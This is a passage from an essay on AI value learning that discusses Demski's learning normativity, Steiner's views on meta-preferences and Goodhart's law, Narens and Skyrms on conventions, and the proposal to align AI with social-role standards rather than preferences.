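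A reviewer of the proposal worried that the first few pieces of feedback would determine how the system interpreted everything after them, and doubted that people could give useful feedback many levels up. Demski replied that the system only has to be able to accept feedback at every level, and that it could learn about the higher levels from what people say about the lower ones.

They also disagreed about whether training needs so many levels. Demski argued that training a powerful system with the noisy-choice formula would eventually give it dramatically wrong ideas about human values, because the formula treats the most probable action as the best one. The reviewer answered that a system can differ from the method used to train it, so a language model trained with the noisy formula could interpret people more carefully than the formula does. If so, a wrong planner at the base level might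 do little harm. But to confirm this, researchers would have to check the system's interpretations against a standard other than the formula.

Demski doesn't claim to have eliminated the starting point, and writes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that "We can't avoid all assumptions". He objects that people who write down a scoring rule assume far more than they mean to. They want to indicate roughly where good things are, but the machine treats the rule as an exact definition of what is good.

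A reader of that essay offered a reason to worry less about the starting point. A theory used to judge itself has to meet its own standards, and few theories do. If many starting theories lead to the same one that does, small errors at the start shouldn't matter. This fits the driver, whose wide corners look like mistakes for any b above −0.5. But unless every starting point leads to the same theory, there must be a boundary where a small error changes the outcome, and a researcher may not know how close to it they are.

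### Lakes and oceans

Steiner's short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* gives a reason to doubt that the starting point should make no difference. Steiner compares a person who follows their meta-preferences to water flowing downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for someone still recognisably human whose preferences are a little more consistent. Or it may reach the Mississippi and flow out into the ocean, which stands for a state where many different people would end up and nothing of the original person would remain.

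The metaphor assumes that people change gradually, but reading one textbook might change someone's meta-preferences abruptly, and it isn't clear whether the new state is near the old one or far from it. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a state within a single jump might count as near. Steiner replied that the problem was how to measure distance.

So the result should depend partly on the starting point, or it won't be about this particular person. But the starting point contains the researcher's assumptions as well as facts about the person. In the driver's equations, b combines his record on bends with a guess about how often people run wide by accident, and mutual correction can't separate the two.

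Meta-preferences don't avoid this, because a researcher has to infer them too. Steiner says that when we say a smoker wants to quit, we might mean that he would take a pill to stop smoking, talks and feels in certain ways, or would change an AI's code to ignore his wish to smoke. One of these might be true of a smoker without the others. Someone who talks about quitting might just want to please his doctor, so the researcher still needs a planner.

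Steiner concedes that learning has to start somewhere. Even the decision to learn human values rather than evolution's is something like a meta-preference, and a machine must have it before it can learn any others. One unsolved problem he lists in *Goodhart: Endgame* is how simple the machine's initial state could be while still allowing it to discover that it should learn about humans.

### No true utility function to recover

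Steiner thinks there is no single correct answer for mutual correction to approach. If he is right, mutual correction is harder to assess. In his view, even complete knowledge of someone's brain would allow several accounts of what they want, and more than one could be an acceptable description of the same physical system.

This changes how Steiner understands Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. In the usual version applied to values, a machine's estimate of what we want will diverge from what we truly want if the machine optimises the estimate hard enough. Steiner replaces "what we truly want" with "other reasonable models of what we want". Researchers can make this comparison because they have other models, even though they don't have the true values.

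He illustrates this with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten rate an ordinary dinner at 8. The strange meal's average is 101.8, so a machine that goes by the average will serve it. Steiner wants the machine to give more weight to the pessimistic models and to stay in situations where the models broadly agree. In his view, averaging would be right if one of the models were true and we didn't know which.

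That contrast seems slightly too strong. Someone who believes in true values can also refuse the strange meal, if they think the tenth model has less than about a 0.6% chance of being right. But they have to justify that low probability, whereas Steiner can simply say that people don't want an AI to act on one model's very high rating when the other models disagree.

His caution also has a drawback. In the comments on *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner wrote that he wouldn't trust even his own judgement in situations chosen to make it give strange results, and would want an AI to recognise and avoid such situations. A reader agreed that they were a problem, but replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new technologies. An AI therefore can't always stay where the models agree. Avoiding unfamiliar situations works for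 the strange meal, but less well for a new medical treatment that some patients need.

A reader of an earlier post in the series wondered whether Steiner needed to talk about models at all, when he could say that people have many preferences that sometimes conflict. Steiner accepted the rewording, but he imagines something more like 10,000 overlapping models, most of them simple patterns, than a few dozen inner characters bargaining with one another. In the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one, he feels the pull of both "save people" and "don't kill people", but he wouldn't resolve the conflict by acting on each preference in turn.

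If no true answer exists, people may still be able to settle on an acceptable one. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) discusses work by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms on how two people might decide who gets the last cookie. Bob says it would give him 3.5 units of happiness, and Alice says 1, but her unit may be larger than his, and nobody can check. Narens and Skyrms regard whatever Bob and Alice agree on as a convention, which could have been different without being wrong. One person's exchange rate between dancing and sweets might also be a convention. A researcher who thought so would no longer have to discover the rate, but would still have to distinguish a rate the person had settled on from one they had reached by mistake.

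### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary with context and change over time. Someone might leave most parties early but stay to the end of their sister's, and a record of when they left wouldn't show why. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, only how to pursue them consistently.

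"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with standards appropriate to its social role. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, and the people it affects would negotiate and agree on what that involves. Learning a reward function would still make sense for narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh their values against one another. An AI could also have preferences that are coherent within each task but don't fit into a single utility function. Demski similarly describes norms as the result of complex negotiation between people, and not necessarily a way of maximising any set of values.

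Like Christiano's narrow value learner, an assistant of this kind wouldn't need an exchange rate between dancing and sweets. In the smoker's case, people could agree on an explicit rule instead of hoping that a machine infers one from his behaviour. The rule could be that an assistant should help someone who has asked for help with quitting, even when he later asks it to order cigarettes, or that it should always do what he asks now.

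But the assistant has to understand its user to follow the rule. Suppose the rule is to warn people when they are about to make a mistake, and its user sets off for a café that has closed. Whether she is making a mistake depends on whether she wants coffee or just a walk. Finding that out is a much smaller problem than inferring everything she values, and the assistant can usually solve it by asking. The people who negotiate the rules can also be mistaken, for instance by agreeing to something whose effects they misunderstand. If they later regret it, someone has to decide whether the agreement or the regret shows what they really accept.

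### Choosing which models count

If there is no true utility function, a researcher doesn't have to find the correct planner for the lowest level. A driver who takes corners wide can be modeled as clumsy or as liking wide corners, and both models can be acceptable. An AI could take actions that are good under both, such as repairing the driver's brakes, and offer steering lessons without insisting on them. A wrong guess about why the driver takes corners wide would then do less damage.

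The researcher still has to decide which models to compare. Steiner's score for models isn't enough to decide this alone, because the model of a reversed driver, who reliably chooses what he wants least, scores almost as well as the model of an ordinary one.

If the researcher admits both models, every outcome's average rating is zero, because whenever one model rates an outcome at 5, the other rates it at −5. The two ratings match only for outcomes the driver doesn't care about. Using the lower rating for each outcome doesn't help, because an outcome he loves and one he hates equally would get the same low rating, and the AI would aim for whatever left him indifferent.

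Steiner recognises that comparing models involves some arbitrary choices, including which models count as describing an agent. He compares these choices to the choice of a programming language and says their effect is finite. But a finite effect can be large, and in the driver's case a difference of two minus signs reverses every recommendation.

The researcher could exclude the reversed driver by requiring that agents tend to do what gets them what they want. This is still a normative assumption, but hardly anyone would object to it, and it is much weaker than a full planner because it doesn't specify how well the driver steers. Armstrong takes some hope from people's agreement about many such assumptions. He says that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias and thinks people are less rational when drunk.

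Agreement about normal people may not help with unusual ones. A reader asked Armstrong about John, who has no values and whose random generator makes him sleep, collect flowers or kill cats. The reader wanted to know whether an AI would notice that John has no values or invent some to explain his behaviour. Armstrong replied that an AI using the assumptions most people share would probably treat John as a "crazy basic human". If every model the AI could compare represented John as an agent, comparing them would never reveal that he wasn't one.
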